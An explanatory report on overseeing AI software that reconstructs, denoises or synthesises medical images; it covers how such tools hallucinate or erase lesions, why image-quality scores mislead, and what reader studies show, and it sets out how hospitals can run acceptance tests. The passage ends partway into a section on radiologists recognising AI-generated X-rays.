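# Human oversight of AI that automatically alters medical images

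## How software alters medical images before anyone reads them

Image-altering software changes a medical picture before a clinician or another program uses it. It may form the picture from a scanner's measurements, remove graininess, sharpen detail, or produce a type of scan that the patient never had. CT and MRI have always needed computers to calculate an image of the body from the X-rays or radio signals the scanner records. For decades, computers did this with fixed physical or mathematical methods. Many scanners now use neural networks, programs that learn from examples instead of following explicit rules. The first commercial product to reconstruct images this way was GE Healthcare's TrueFidelity in 2019, according to *A review of image processing and analysis of computed tomography images*. All the major manufacturers now sell scanners with built-in neural networks, according to *Artificial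 intelligence in imaging diagnosis of liver tumors*.

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) keeps a public list of authorised medical devices that use artificial intelligence (AI). Alshahrani (2026), in *Growth, Specialty Distribution, and Regulatory Pathways of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Medical Devices*, counted 1,614 authorisations on it up to June 2026. Radiology accounted for 1,230, and 399 were for imaging systems such as CT, MRI and ultrasound machines, where users may notice the AI less readily than they would a separate program. The 399 is only a rough guide to how common image-altering software is, because Alshahrani sorted the entries by regulatory product code and did not check what the AI does in each machine. The count also does not measure how many hospitals use each device.

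Better-known medical AI adds findings to an image without changing the image itself. *AI in Musculoskeletal Imaging* (Albano, Basile and colleagues, 2026) describes two fracture detectors, BoneView and RBfracture, that label a radiograph "positive", "doubtful" or "negative" and draw boxes around suspected fractures. If a box is wrong, the radiologist can look at the bone in the unaltered radiograph and disagree. When software alters the image itself, the radiologist can check the original only if someone has kept it. AuntMinnie's *New taxonomy clarifies function and data inputs of AI medical devices* summarises a taxonomy of FDA-authorised products that makes a similar distinction between AI that generates data and AI that analyses it, although the first group also includes programs that only guide the person operating the scanner.

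### From measurement to screen

When a patient has an MRI scan of the knee, the scanner records its measurements in k-space, which represents the image's spatial frequencies rather than the brightness at each point. A complete set takes a long time to collect, and patients get uncomfortable and move, so many scans skip some of the measurements. Reconstruction turns the collected measurements into an image. Conventional reconstruction uses a fixed method, while deep learning reconstruction uses a neural network trained on earlier scans.

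Albano and colleagues distinguish two designs. In one, the network works on the raw k-space data and helps form the image. In the other, a conventional method produces a first image and the network then cleans it up. Developers commonly train either kind on measurements paired with good target images, adjusting the network until its output is close to the targets. Heckel, Jacob and colleagues (2024) note in *Deep learning for accelerated and robust MRI reconstruction* that some of the best-performing methods alternate between two steps. The first brings the image closer to the measurements, and the second uses a neural network to remove noise and artefacts. This processing typically happens inside the scanner or in specialised software beside it, as *The Effect of AI on the Radiologist Workforce* points out, so the radiologist receives an ordinary-looking series of images.

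Next, software can denoise the image. A lower X-ray dose in CT, or a lower dose of radioactive tracer in positron emission tomography (PET), gives a grainier picture, which a neural network can smooth. *The Current Landscape of Artificial Intelligence in Positron Emission Tomography (PET) Imaging* describes a network that turned whole-body PET scans at an eighth of the usual tracer dose into images resembling full-dose ones, with lesions similarly detectable. Super-resolution software fills in finer pixels than the input contained.

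PET needs another correction that most patients never hear about. Tissue absorbs or scatters some of the photons that the tracer gives off, so deep or dense regions look emptier than they are. Attenuation correction compensates, and the adjustments are large. In a typical head the correction factor reaches about 7 along a single line through the tissue, and in some parts of the brain the correction amplifies the reconstructed signal by as much as 13, according to Jehl, Bonta and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond CT*. A combined PET/CT machine works out the correction from its CT scan. A PET-only brain scanner has no CT, and deep learning offers two substitutes. A network can predict a synthetic CT from the uncorrected PET image, from which a conventional method then calculates the correction. Or a network can go straight from the uncorrected PET image to the corrected one. The direct route saves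 a reconstruction step, but it relies entirely on the network and may be more prone to invented structures. The first route leaves behind an intermediate picture that someone can inspect. In the commercial brain scanners that Jehl and colleagues surveyed, simpler methods still dominate. (Some of the paper's authors work for Positrigo, which makes one of those scanners.)

Synthetic CT is also used in radiotherapy. *Synthetic CT imaging for pelvic and abdominal MR-only radiotherapy* (Gaban, Pisaturo and colleagues, 2026) explains that planners need the tissue's electron density to calculate a radiation dose, and that MRI does not measure it. A network can translate the MRI into a CT-like image that supplies the missing values. *Artificial Intelligence in Image Assisted Radiation Oncology* reports that synthetic CT has entered routine use at several institutions, made either from MRI for prostate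 treatment or from cone-beam CT, the lower-quality CT that some treatment machines take.

How far a translated image can be trusted depends on what it is used for. In *Hallucinations in medical devices* (2025), the FDA researchers Granstedt, Kc and colleagues warn that false content is to be expected when two kinds of scan rest on very different physics, and they give CT from PET as an example of a translation better not attempted. Yet the first route to attenuation correction does generate CT from PET, and Jehl and colleagues report errors typically below 5% across brain regions. These positions are compatible because the synthetic CT only has to yield a correction at PET's coarse resolution and is not used for diagnosis. The FDA researchers' warning would apply in full if someone used it to diagnose a skull fracture, for example.

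A pathologist normally looks at a thin slice of tissue that a laboratory has dyed, because undyed tissue is nearly transparent under an ordinary microscope. In virtual staining, a network takes a microscope image of the undyed slice and produces a picture of how it would look with the dye. *A robust and scalable framework for hallucination detection in virtual tissue staining* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2025) lists speed, lower cost and the chance to show several stains of the same tissue among the advantages. According to *Optical digital twins for disease prevention, diagnosis, therapy, and intervention*, the result depends on tissue composition, natural fluorescence and staining chemistry, which vary from sample to sample, and no reliable set of equations describes how these factors determine it.

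### Why the software has to guess

For scanners such a model does exist. Heckel and colleagues write it as

y = Ax + n

where x is the true image, as a list of pixel values, A stands for what the scanner does to it, n is noise, and y is the list of numbers that the scanner records. In MRI, A combines the conversion to spatial frequencies, the sensitivities of the receiving coils, and the omission of whatever the scan skipped. Reconstruction means working back from y to x. When the scan has skipped measurements there are usually fewer independent equations than unknowns, and many different images give the same y.

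In a simple example, a scanner records only the sum of two pixels, and the reading is 10. The pixels could be (5,5), (9,1) or (2,8). Changing (5,5) to (9,1) means adding (4,−4), which sums to zero and so leaves the reading unchanged. All such changes form the null space of A, the scanner's measurement operator. Any image splits into a part that the measurement determines and a part in the null space, and *NullFlow* (2026) builds its reconstruction method on this decomposition. For (9,1), the two parts are (5,5) and (4,−4). The reading of 10 determines only the first part, so the second has to come from another source.

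It comes from expectations about what images look like. Conventional methods write these down as a formula and search for the image x that makes

‖Ax − y‖² + λR(x)

as small as possible. The first term grows when the image disagrees with the measurements, the second grows when the image is of a kind the designer considers unlikely, and λ sets the balance between them. Suppose R penalises large pixel values by their squares. The answer then lands close to (5,5). Suppose instead that R favours images with few non-zero values, and the answer becomes (10,0) or (0,10). Neither rule knows any anatomy, but both are explicit, and people who work with such methods learn what their failures look like.

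A neural network learns from its training scans which pixel values are likely. If neighbouring pixels nearly always matched in those scans, the network will tend to return (5,5). When a patient's true values are (9,1), perhaps because of a small bright lesion, this removes the lesion from the image. If a bright pixel beside a dark one was common in the training scans, the network may add a false lesion to the image of a healthy patient whose true values are (5,5). Granstedt and colleagues describe this learned information as "not specific to the person being scanned" and add that even a large collection of scans may lack rare abnormalities.

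Checking an image against the scanner's measurements cannot prove it correct, because different images can produce the same measurements, just as 9 + 1 and 5 + 5 both make 10. *Data-Consistent Learning of Inverse Problems* (2026) describes designs that let the network change only the null space, the part of the image that the measurements do not determine, so that its output always agrees with what the scanner recorded. This prevents errors that contradict the data, but false content that fits the data is still possible, and the paper describes it as to some extent unavoidable. Granstedt and colleagues note that a network restricted in this way also cannot remove noise from the measured part of the image.

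In *On Hallucinations in Inverse Problems*, Iagaru, Gottschling and colleagues (2026) examine how large the false content can get. They start from the feasible set, which contains all the realistic images that could have produced a given measurement, allowing for noise. In the toy case without noise, if pixels cannot be negative, the set runs from (0,10) to (10,0). If neighbouring pixels in realistic images never differ by more than 2, it shrinks to the stretch between (4,6) and (6,4). Iagaru and colleagues prove that if a method's outputs are always realistic and always fit the measurements, it cannot insert a false detail larger than a limit determined by these sets. They also prove that a method will insert some false details that are small relative to the size of the feasible set if its output barely changes with noise, or if it fits the measurements and produces only a narrow range of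 answers.

A hospital therefore cannot solve the problem by changing supplier, but it can reduce it by using a slower scan that takes more measurements. The reassuring part of the theory assumes that the patient's true image belongs to the set of realistic images, which in practice often means the training and validation examples. An image of an unusual tumour may fall outside that set, so the reassurance may not apply to it.

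### What processing can and cannot add

According to a theorem called the data processing inequality, processing an image cannot add information about the patient. Let Y be the answer to a clinical question, such as whether there is a tumour, let X be the original image data, and let M be any processed version of X. Then I(Y;M) ≤ I(Y;X), where I, the mutual information, measures how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about the other. For example, a program that turns a reading of 10 into (9,1) does so for every patient whose reading is 10, so anyone who sees (9,1) learns nothing about the patient beyond the reading of 10.

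Processing can still make images easier for radiologists to read. The inequality concerns the total information in an image, which only an ideal observer could use, and people are not ideal observers. *Observer-usable Information as a Task-specific Image Quality Metric* (Lu, Sengupta and colleagues, 2025) instead measures the information that a given class of observers can extract. Processing can increase this usable information, which is the real argument for denoising. In simulated images, *Impact of deep learning-based image super-resolution on binary signal detection* (2021) found that super-resolution did not help an ideal observer but did help some weaker computer observers in certain cases. It also found that higher scores on the usual measures of image quality did not reliably go with better detection.

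So the gain is possible but has to be shown for a particular task and reader. In *Image Quality in the Era of Artificial Intelligence*, another FDA paper, Delfino, Granstedt and colleagues (2026) worry most about the gap between how good an image looks and how much information it contains. Readers can tell that a scan was poor when a conventional image is blurred or grainy. AI can remove the blur and grain without restoring the lost information. In a CT study the paper cites, readers scored low-dose AI images slightly higher for quality than standard-dose conventional ones, but found fewer liver metastases in the AI images.

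### What counts as a hallucination

Granstedt and colleagues define hallucinations as plausible errors and divide them by impact. An impactful hallucination worsens performance on the task, while a benign one has no significant effect. Errors that are obvious and traceable to a known weakness of the device are not hallucinations, however much harm they do. The paper gives two CT examples of impactful errors. Streaks from a scan that covered too few angles are not hallucinations, because they are plain to see and easy to explain. In the other image, a super-resolution network working from a quarter-resolution version hallucinated two loops of bowel and some plaque-like features. These were evident only beside a reference image made from full measurements by a conventional method.

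How plausible an error looks depends on who reads the image, and its impact depends on what they are looking for, so the same error can fall into different categories in different departments. Its category can also change over time, because a false detail that was irrelevant to the original question may matter when another doctor opens the scan a year later.

Published figures are hard to use for the same reason. Iagaru and colleagues argue that hallucinations are not rare, and cite a clinical study of Deep Resolve Boost, a commercial MRI reconstruction product, on accelerated scans. Image quality was good or fair in 94.5% of cases, but new artefacts appeared in 84.8% of the accelerated sequences. A few looked like disease in the temporal lobes, where other sequences from the same examinations showed no lesion. The result is worrying, but the 84.8% figure includes new artefacts of every kind,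 so it is not the share of scans with a convincing false lesion.

Definitions of hallucination also differ on whether removal counts. The *DREAM* report on nuclear medicine (Xia, Bayerlein and colleagues, 2025) recommends limiting the term to abnormalities or artefacts that the AI has created, that look realistic, and that a reference scan shows to be false. This excludes real lesions replaced with normal-looking tissue and uniform shifts in intensity, which the report classes as general errors or biases. Xia and colleagues argue that hallucinations in nuclear medicine are mostly small additions, but acknowledge that others define the term more widely. This distinction is hard to maintain even within the report, whose examples include a denoised heart perfusion scan with "false negative perfusion", which sounds more like a removal than an addition.

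Other researchers classify the errors by how easy they are to see. *Hallucination-Aware Diffusion Sampling for Inverse Problems via Robust Prior Updates* (2026) uses "Type I" for false content that readers can often spot from the image alone and "Type II" for details that look reasonable until compared with the truth. Huang and colleagues make a similar distinction for virtual stains, separating blur or aberrant colour from invented tumour cells in benign tissue. The FDA researchers would generally call only the second kind hallucinations.

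For oversight, the most useful definition of a hallucination is a plausible error in an altered image that either adds a structure the patient does not have or removes a real one. It keeps the FDA researchers' test of plausibility. A supplier that follows the DREAM definition could truthfully report a hallucination rate of zero for software that erases metastases, so a hospital should ask which definition the supplier used for any rate it reports.

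### Who is in the loop

Altered images can support clinical decisions directly, when a clinician looks at them, or indirectly, when another program uses them to measure a tumour, flag a finding or calculate a dose and passes the result to the clinician. Both uses are clinical decision support in the everyday sense, though the law defines decision support software in its own way. Indirect use adds a risk, because a program can be sensitive to changes that a person would ignore. According to *Low-Dose CT in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, a detection model trained on conventionally reconstructed CT may do worse on deep learning reconstructions, which have a different fine texture.

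Hospitals can place people around the alteration in four ways. The last column applies each to synthetic CT for radiotherapy, as an illustration.

| Arrangement | What happens before use | With synthetic CT |
|---|---|---|
| Per-image review, the strict form of "human in the loop" | A qualified person accepts or rejects every altered image | A physicist examines each synthetic CT before planning starts |
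| Review by exception | An automatic check selects the images that a person must review, and the rest pass | The physicist sees only those that the check has flagged |
| System supervision, or "human on the loop" | Nobody reviews each image, but people watch samples and statistics and can stop the software | The physicist audits a monthly sample and can switch the department back to real CT |
| Full automation | Nobody reviews the alteration | Planning software uses every synthetic CT as it arrives |

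Rejecting an image makes sense only if another image can replace it. The replacement is either a conventional reconstruction of the same measurements or a repeat scan. If the scanner has already discarded the measurements, a repeat scan is the only option.

Albano and colleagues write that reconstruction tools work in the background "without removing the radiologist from the decision-making process", which is true of the diagnosis but not necessarily of the alteration. If a CT scanner sends only deep learning reconstructions to the reading room, and nobody samples or checks them, the hospital has fully automated the alteration, however carefully the radiologist then reads every scan. To oversee the alteration, the radiologist would have to know that software had changed the image, have some means of judging the change, and be able to refuse the result. Often the radiologist does not know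 that the image was changed. Delfino and colleagues note that a reader who is unaware that AI has enhanced an image may be less likely to recognise its limits, and will then do nothing to allow for them.

Human oversight can also differ between steps of the same examination. In a brain PET scan, a physicist might inspect the synthetic CT used for attenuation correction, while nobody checks the denoising step that follows.

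## Testing whether disease stays visible after processing

People judge the quality of a medical image by calculating a score from its pixels, asking radiologists how good it looks, or measuring how well readers can do a clinical task with it. Delfino and colleagues compare these approaches and warn that they do not always give the same result. Scores and ratings are easier to produce than task-based assessments, but an image that has lost a lesion can still receive a good score or rating.

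### Scores, ratings and tasks

Some scores need only the processed image. The signal-to-noise ratio is the average brightness of a region divided by its graininess, and the contrast-to-noise ratio is the difference in brightness between two tissues divided by the graininess. Other scores compare the image with a reference image. The root mean squared error (RMSE) is the square root of the average squared difference between corresponding pixels, so lower is better. The peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR) expresses the same error on a scale where higher is better. The structural similarity index (SSIM) compares local patterns of brightness and contrast, and reaches 1 when the two images are identical.

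These comparisons average over the whole image, so erasing a small lesion barely changes the score. Suppose an image of 256 × 256 pixels has noise of 10 units and contains a lesion of 5 × 5 pixels that is 50 units darker than its surroundings. A program halves the noise but erases the lesion. The erased lesion adds 25 × 50² = 62,500 to the sum of squared errors, which is less than 1 when averaged over 65,536 pixels. The RMSE falls from 10 to about 5.1, compared with 5.0 if the program had kept the lesion.

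Good scores on SSIM or the mean squared error also call for caution because, as Delfino and colleagues note, developers often train networks to optimise these metrics. A good score on the metric used in training mostly confirms that the training worked.

For a subjective rating, radiologists typically score each image from 1 (poor) to 5 (excellent). This method uses the judgment of the people who will use the images, and it doesn't require choosing a task first. But different radiologists interpret the scores differently, and they cannot mark an image down for a missing lesion if they don't know it was there.

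In a task-based assessment, readers look for something specific, such as metastases. Researchers then compare the readers' answers with a reference standard, the best available evidence of what the patient has, which may come from a biopsy, another type of scan or later follow-up. If the test uses a phantom, an artificial object built for testing scanners, its designers know the answer in advance. Researchers usually report sensitivity, the share of diseased cases that readers find, and specificity, the share of healthy cases that they correctly clear. These tests are slow and expensive, and the results may hold only for the scanner settings, software version and readers tested. Nobody can test every use of a general-purpose scanner, and the FDA generally does not ask manufacturers to.

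Delfino and colleagues illustrate the difference with a brain MRI from fastMRI, a public collection of scans. They added a simulated lesion and reconstructed the image as if the scan had been four or eight times faster, once with a conventional method and once with a neural network. Both methods preserve the lesion at fourfold acceleration and lose it at eightfold. The conventional eightfold image is so poor that a radiologist would probably distrust it, but the network's looks good enough for a diagnosis, with no visible sign that anything is missing. The root-mean-square error (RMSE) is misleading too, because it is lower for the network's eightfold image than for the conventional fourfold image, which still shows the lesion. One simulated lesion cannot show how often this happens in practice.

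Hospitals will nevertheless encounter many claims based on radiologists' ratings of images. *Deep learning MRI halves scan time and preserves image quality* compares images from 26 patients, which four neuroradiologists scored on a five-point scale. *Improving visibility of small anatomical details* suggests that deep learning may permit lower CT doses, based on five radiologists' assessments of a chest phantom and a dried human lung. Such ratings are a fair guide to whether radiologists will like the images, but they provide little evidence of how many lesions radiologists will find.

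Task-based tests can use a model observer instead of human readers. A model observer is a mathematical procedure that decides from the pixels whether a lesion is present. *One Step Is Optimal* (2026) reports such a test on low-dose CT, with artificial lesions inserted into real scans. For lesions with a contrast of 160 Hounsfield units (HU, the CT brightness scale, on which water is 0 and air is −1,000), detectability fell after denoising in all 27 runs, even though PSNR and SSIM improved. The loss depended on the lesion's contrast. Some of the denoising networks also made the remaining noise coarser.

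Image-quality scores can also exaggerate a real benefit. In *Evaluating the resolution of AI-based accelerated MR reconstruction* (2026), a network achieved much higher PSNR and SSIM than a simple conventional method. When the task was to tell two neighbouring points from one short line at 4.9-fold acceleration, the network did better than the conventional method for objects 4 or 5 mm long, but about the same for objects 6 to 8 mm long.

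### When a lower dose hides behind a smoother image

Radiology faced a similar problem with iterative reconstruction, a conventional method that refines the image in repeated passes. It reached the CT market in 2009, with reported noise reductions of around 75% in water phantoms. Radiologists then greatly reduced the radiation dose to patients. The results were mixed, and lesions became harder to detect in routine abdominal scans, according to *Protocol Optimization Considerations for Implementing Deep Learning CT Reconstruction* (Szczykutowicz, Nett and colleagues, 2021).

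Similarly, readers in the CT study that the FDA researchers cite preferred the low-dose AI images but found fewer metastases in them. Jensen, Gupta and colleagues (2022), in *Reduced-Dose Deep Learning Reconstruction for Abdominal CT of Liver Metastases*, scanned 51 patients at standard and reduced doses in the same breath hold. With deep learning and 65% less radiation, readers found 47 of the 65 lesions that measured 5 mm or less, compared with 63 at the standard dose with filtered back projection, an older conventional method. Because the dose and the algorithm changed together, the comparison cannot show which change caused readers to miss more lesions.

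*Deep learning reconstruction for detection of liver lesions* (Njølstad, Jensen and colleagues, 2025) separated the two. The researchers recruited 44 patients in Norway with known liver metastases from cancers of the digestive tract or pancreas. After one injection of contrast agent, each patient had a standard scan and two extra scans of the upper abdomen, which averaged 54% and 36% of the standard dose. The researchers reconstructed every scan with both an iterative method and TrueFidelity at its highest strength, producing six sets of images per patient.

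Two radiologists, each with more than 20 years' experience, read all the sets in random order without knowing the patient's history, the dose or the method. They marked suspected lesions and rated their confidence from 1 to 5. A lesion counted as detected if at least one of them rated it 3 or higher. A third radiologist determined which lesions were actually present, using the standard-dose scans and all the patient's earlier and later imaging. The final count was 348 lesions of up to 20 mm, 297 of them metastases and 51 benign.

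| Dose | Reconstruction | Noise in the liver (HU) | Detected, up to 10 mm (of 233) | Detected, over 10 and up to 20 mm (of 115) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Conventional | 11.2 | 185 (79.4%) | 104 (90.4%) |
| Standard | Deep learning | 7.0 | 184 (79.0%) | 105 (91.3%) |
| Medium | Conventional | 13.5 | 130 (55.8%) | 92 (80.0%) |
| Medium | Deep learning | 8.1 | 128 (54.9%) | 99 (86.1%) |
| Low | Conventional | 15.4 | 102 (43.8%) | 99 (86.1%) |
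| Low | Deep learning | 8.8 | 105 (45.1%) | 100 (87.0%) |

Judging these images by noise would favor the ones in which the radiologists found fewer small lesions. The low-dose deep learning images had less noise than the standard-dose conventional images (8.8 versus 11.2 HU), but the radiologists found only 105 of the small lesions in them, compared with 185 in the conventional images. For example, both readers clearly saw one 9 mm metastasis in the standard-dose conventional images but missed it in the deep learning images at the two lower doses.

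At each dose, the two methods did not differ significantly. In a statistical model that adjusted for dose and lesion size, the odds of detection with deep learning were 1.11 times those with conventional reconstruction (95% confidence interval 0.82 to 1.49). Each percentage-point reduction in dose lowered the odds by about 5%. Lesions were therefore missed because of the lower dose, and denoising hid the fact that they had been lost.

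The study has some weaknesses. The reduced-dose scans were taken slightly later, when the contrast agent had begun to fade and the liver was 6 to 7 HU darker, so timing may explain part of the drop from the standard dose. Timing is unlikely to explain the further drop from medium to low dose, because liver brightness differed by only 0.7 HU between them, and it does not affect the comparison of methods within a dose. The reference standard drew on the standard-dose scans, which may have slightly favoured those scans. The readers had no earlier scans to consult, though in practice they often would. The study covers only one manufacturer's software at one strength.

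For lesions over 10 mm, detection on low-dose deep-learning images was not significantly worse than on standard-dose conventional images. Njølstad and colleagues therefore think lower doses may be possible in, for example, follow-up of stable disease. The same images would be inadequate for a surgeon deciding how much of a liver to remove, who also needs to see the small metastases.

### Using a detection program as the reader

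Reader studies take so long that researchers have looked for substitutes, such as programs that search for disease. Van Lohuizen, Roest and colleagues (2024) used one in *Assessing deep learning reconstruction for faster prostate MRI*, a study of scans from 1,535 men at three Dutch hospitals. They removed part of the k-space data corresponding to finished T2-weighted images, a standard type of MRI that shows anatomy, to imitate scans four or eight times faster. A neural network trained to maximise SSIM then restored the images. Expert radiologists had already outlined the likely cancers in 306 test cases, and a separate network searched those cases for them.

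The restoration raised SSIM from 0.68 to 0.78 at fourfold acceleration and from 0.51 to 0.67 at eightfold. Cancer detection did not recover to the same extent. On a measure that combines sensitivity with the number of false alarms, the program scored 1.58 on the full scans. At fourfold acceleration it scored 1.29 without the restoration and 1.33 with it, which was not a statistically significant difference. Per patient, sensitivity stayed at 0.84, but specificity fell from 0.75 to 0.54, so the share of men without a likely cancer who got a false alarm rose from 25% to 46%.

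The detection program needed less than half an hour for 918 image sets, which van Lohuizen and colleagues estimate would take a radiologist two to three weeks. They did not retrain it on restored images, in case it learned to treat the network's errors as normal. Some of the drop may therefore come from unfamiliar texture that would not trouble a person. To check, they asked an experienced radiologist to compare 30 pairs of images and say where restoration had changed the findings. The radiologist's agreement with the program was only 0.2 at fourfold acceleration and 0.4 at eightfold, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The acceleration was also simulated, and the program analysed only one of the several types of image that radiologists use for the prostate.

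A hospital could still run a detection program on a large archive to find cases where it gives different results for the two versions of an image, and have radiologists examine them. But the hospital should not let the program decide whether the reconstruction is safe, because the agreement is too weak.

### Where deep learning reconstruction helps

Several studies have found improvements. Kanan, Pereira and colleagues (2024), in *Deep learning CT reconstruction improves liver metastases detection*, reconstructed the same scans of 121 patients in different ways, so the dose never changed. One of their two readers counted 733 metastases with high-strength deep learning and 686 with iterative reconstruction, while the other's counts barely differed. More convincingly, both readers found more metastases with deep learning in 10 patients, and other scans confirmed 14 extra metastases in these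 patients, with a median size of 7 mm. In one patient, however, both readers saw an 11 mm metastasis on the conventional images but missed it on the deep learning ones.

In *Low-contrast lesion detection in neck CT*, Bellmann, Peng and colleagues (2024) had 13 readers search for faint 1 cm lesions in phantoms that copied a real patient's anatomy. They measured performance by the area under the curve (AUC), which is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect separation of images with and without a lesion. The AUC was 0.724 with deep learning, 0.696 with iterative reconstruction and 0.671 with filtered back projection. Cutting the dose by 90% made no significant difference to the deep learning results. This may not contradict the liver study, because Njølstad and colleagues also found little loss for lesions over 10 mm. Bellmann and colleagues tested only one lesion size and one patient's anatomy,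 and they caution that results may be worse for smaller features.

*Super-resolution deep learning reconstruction improves brain MRI quality and detection of metastases* (Asari, Yasaka and colleagues, 2025) compared two deep learning methods on the same MRI scans of 47 patients. Overall detection performance rose from 0.797 to 0.842 with super-resolution. Sensitivity did not change significantly for any of the three readers, and all three raised fewer false alarms. The study did not include conventional images, so it cannot show whether either method improves on them.

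Disease can also stay visible on faster scans. In *Deep Learning-Driven Abbreviated Shoulder MRI Protocols*, a prospective study of 88 patients, four radiologists detected 95–98% of rotator cuff tears on scans accelerated fourfold. Kanan and colleagues cite a study in which liver CT with deep learning, at a third of the standard dose, matched standard-dose CT for detecting malignant tumours. In *Deep learning reconstruction enhances image quality in contrast-enhanced CT venography*, however, readers rated the new images better overall but were not significantly better at finding blood clots.

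The benefit may also depend on the reader. In *Deep-learning reconstruction for noncontrast head computed tomography*, Kim, Hwang and colleagues (2026) had two trainees and two neuroradiologists look for fresh strokes in 100 emergency patients. Later MRI showed a fresh stroke in half of them. All four readers preferred the deep learning images to the conventional ones. The trainees' AUC rose from 0.844 to 0.888 with deep learning, but the neuroradiologists' fell from 0.911 to 0.857. Among the 50 patients without a fresh stroke, one neuroradiologist gave a high probability of stroke to 3 on conventional images and 11 on deep learning images. Kim and colleagues suspect that the processing made old damage more conspicuous. Four readers are too few to settle how experience matters. In the stroke patients, every reader found the lesions clearer on the deep learning images, and a study limited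 to those patients would have missed the false alarms.

The liver results suggest that a cautious hospital would first add deep learning reconstruction without changing its dose or scan time. This has a fair chance of bringing a modest benefit, although the stroke study shows that it can also cause harm. Using the cleaner appearance of the images to justify a lower dose or a shorter scan is riskier and needs stronger evidence.

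### A local acceptance test

Published studies rarely match a hospital's own scanner, settings and patients, so the hospital needs to run its own test before adopting the software. Professional guidance is of limited help. The American College of Radiology (ACR) and the Society for Imaging Informatics in Medicine (SIIM) have issued recommendations that include acceptance testing, as DI Europe's *ACR Approves First Practice Parameter for Imaging AI* reports. But the *ACR SIIM Practice Parameter for Imaging Artificial Intelligence* excludes AI for image acquisition and reconstruction.

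Suppose a hospital wants to halve the radiation dose of its liver CT scans and rely on deep learning to clean up the images. It first defines each clinical task narrowly enough to measure, such as "finding metastases of 5 to 10 mm in adults with colorectal cancer" rather than "assessing the liver". Telling metastases from benign lesions is a separate task and needs its own test. The hospital can't test everything, so it picks the tasks where the change is most likely to do harm and those where a mistake would be most serious for the patient. It also records the exact software version, strength setting and dose under test.

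A hospital's test cases should include many lesions at the limit of what radiologists can detect, like those Bellmann and colleagues chose. If every lesion is large and obvious, both methods will score close to 100% and the test won't show a difference between them. To measure false alarms, the hospital also needs patients without the disease, particularly those with harmless features that resemble it.

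The test set should also include very large patients, people with metal implants or anatomy altered by surgery, and rare tumours, because the training data may have included few such cases. There will seldom be enough of them for reliable statistics. Even if readers find all of 30 rare lesions, the true miss rate could be as high as about 10%. The team should therefore review each case and report every failure individually. Simulated lesions can fill some gaps, but they may be easier or harder to see than real ones.

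The hospital then obtains paired images. Reconstructing one scan in two ways shows what the algorithm does, but our example hospital is also changing the dose. It needs the design that Njølstad and colleagues used, with both doses and both reconstruction methods, or at least a comparison of the new combination of dose and algorithm with its current practice. The extra scans expose patients to more radiation, so they require ethical approval and consent. Extra MRI scans avoid the radiation but take more of the patient's time. Removing measurements from a complete MRI scan is easier but somewhat less realistic. Either way, someone must arrange beforehand to save the raw measurements. Kanan and colleagues had to exclude patients whose raw data or reconstructions were missing.

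The reference standard should come from outside the images under test. Kim and colleagues used MRI to establish which patients had strokes, and other studies used follow-up scans. If testers base the standard even partly on the altered images, they can record a convincing false lesion as real.

Readers should not know the diagnosis, the dose or the method. The team removes labels from the images and shuffles their order, though experienced readers may still recognise processed images by their smoother texture. The two versions of a patient's scan should appear in different sessions, far enough apart for memories to fade. Asari and colleagues left at least a week, and Kanan and colleagues a month. The stroke results are a good reason to include both trainees and specialists. Readers should rate their confidence and mark where each lesion is, so that a lucky guess in the wrong place does not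 count as a detection.

The hospital sets a margin for the largest acceptable loss in detection before anyone sees the results. A margin of 5 percentage points means accepting up to 5 more missed lesions in every 100. Choosing the margin is a clinical judgement, so the doctors who treat these patients should make it. They should also set a separate margin for false alarms. The software passes only if the whole confidence interval for the loss is below the margin.

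A finding of "no significant difference" is not enough, because a small enough test will almost always produce one, however bad the software is. Suppose readers find 80 of 100 lesions on the conventional images and 78 on the new ones, with 7 found only on the new images and 9 only on the conventional ones. The difference is not significant, but the 95% confidence interval runs from roughly 10 points worse to 6 points better. With a 5-point margin, the hospital has not shown that the software is acceptable.

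The margin largely determines the size of the sample. Njølstad and colleagues planned for 235 lesions, a figure that a standard formula reproduces:

n = (1.645 + 0.842)² × 2p(1 − p) / δ²

Here p is the expected detection rate and δ is the margin. The number 1.645 limits the chance of wrongly accepting software that is worse by the full margin to 5%, and 0.842 gives an 80% chance of accepting software that is truly as good. With p = 0.95 and δ = 0.05, n is 235. But the radiologists found only 83% of lesions at the standard dose, and with p = 0.83 the formula gives about 700, so overestimating the detection rate can make a test far too small.

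The formula assumes that the two sets of images show different lesions. When both show the same ones, what matters is D, the share of lesions that readers find with only one of the two methods. If the methods are equally good overall, the requirement becomes roughly

n = 6.18 × D / δ²

With D = 0.10 and a 5-point margin, the test needs about 250 lesions. Readers tend to find or miss lesions in the same patient together, so ten lesions in one liver provide less information than ten in different people. The usual correction multiplies n by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of lesions per patient and ρ measures how similar their results are. With eight lesions per patient and ρ = 0.1, the total rises to about 420 lesions from 53 patients. A statistician should do the final calculation, using a pilot reading to estimate D and ρ.

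Many hospitals will not manage this alone. They can pool cases with hospitals that use the same scanner and software, or accept a wider margin and disclose it. The example hospital can also keep its current dose, which removes the largest risk and much of the need for proof.

Finally, the hospital states which uses the result does not cover. Its approval might read: "Accepted at half dose for follow-up of known liver metastases over 10 mm in adults, on this scanner, with this software version at medium strength. Not accepted for finding new metastases, planning surgery or scanning children, or as input to other programs." Both radiologists and the staff who book scans need to see that list, because the booking staff choose each patient's protocol. The team should also keep the test cases for use after updates. In *Clinical evaluation and regression test of a commercial deep‐learning auto‐segmentation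 model*, Barati, Duan and colleagues advise this for software that outlines organs.

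## What radiologists notice in an altered image

An acceptance test shows how readers perform on a sample of patients. In daily use, a hospital also hopes that its radiologists will notice when an altered image is wrong. Noticing can mean recognising that AI generated or processed the image, locating the false structure in it, or resisting a wrong suggestion from AI, such as a box drawn around healthy bone. A radiologist can have one of these abilities without the others. For example, someone who recognises the smooth texture of a deep learning reconstruction at a glance may not know which of six lesions in it is false.

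Studies of whether radiologists can recognize fake images have mainly used synthetic X-rays, and studies of whether they resist software errors have mainly used detection software that gives wrong answers. Researchers have hardly tested whether radiologists can locate a false structure in an altered scan, which is the ability that oversight of image-altering software depends on most.

### Recognising the work of AI

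*Deepfake X-Rays Fool Radiologists and AI* (2026), a press release from the Radiological Society of North America, describes a study in which Tordjman and colleagues gave 17 radiologists from six countries 264 X-rays, half real and half generated by AI. One set covered various parts of the body, and ChatGPT generated its synthetic images. The other set contained only chest X-rays, and its synthetic images came from RoentGen, a specialised model from Stanford.

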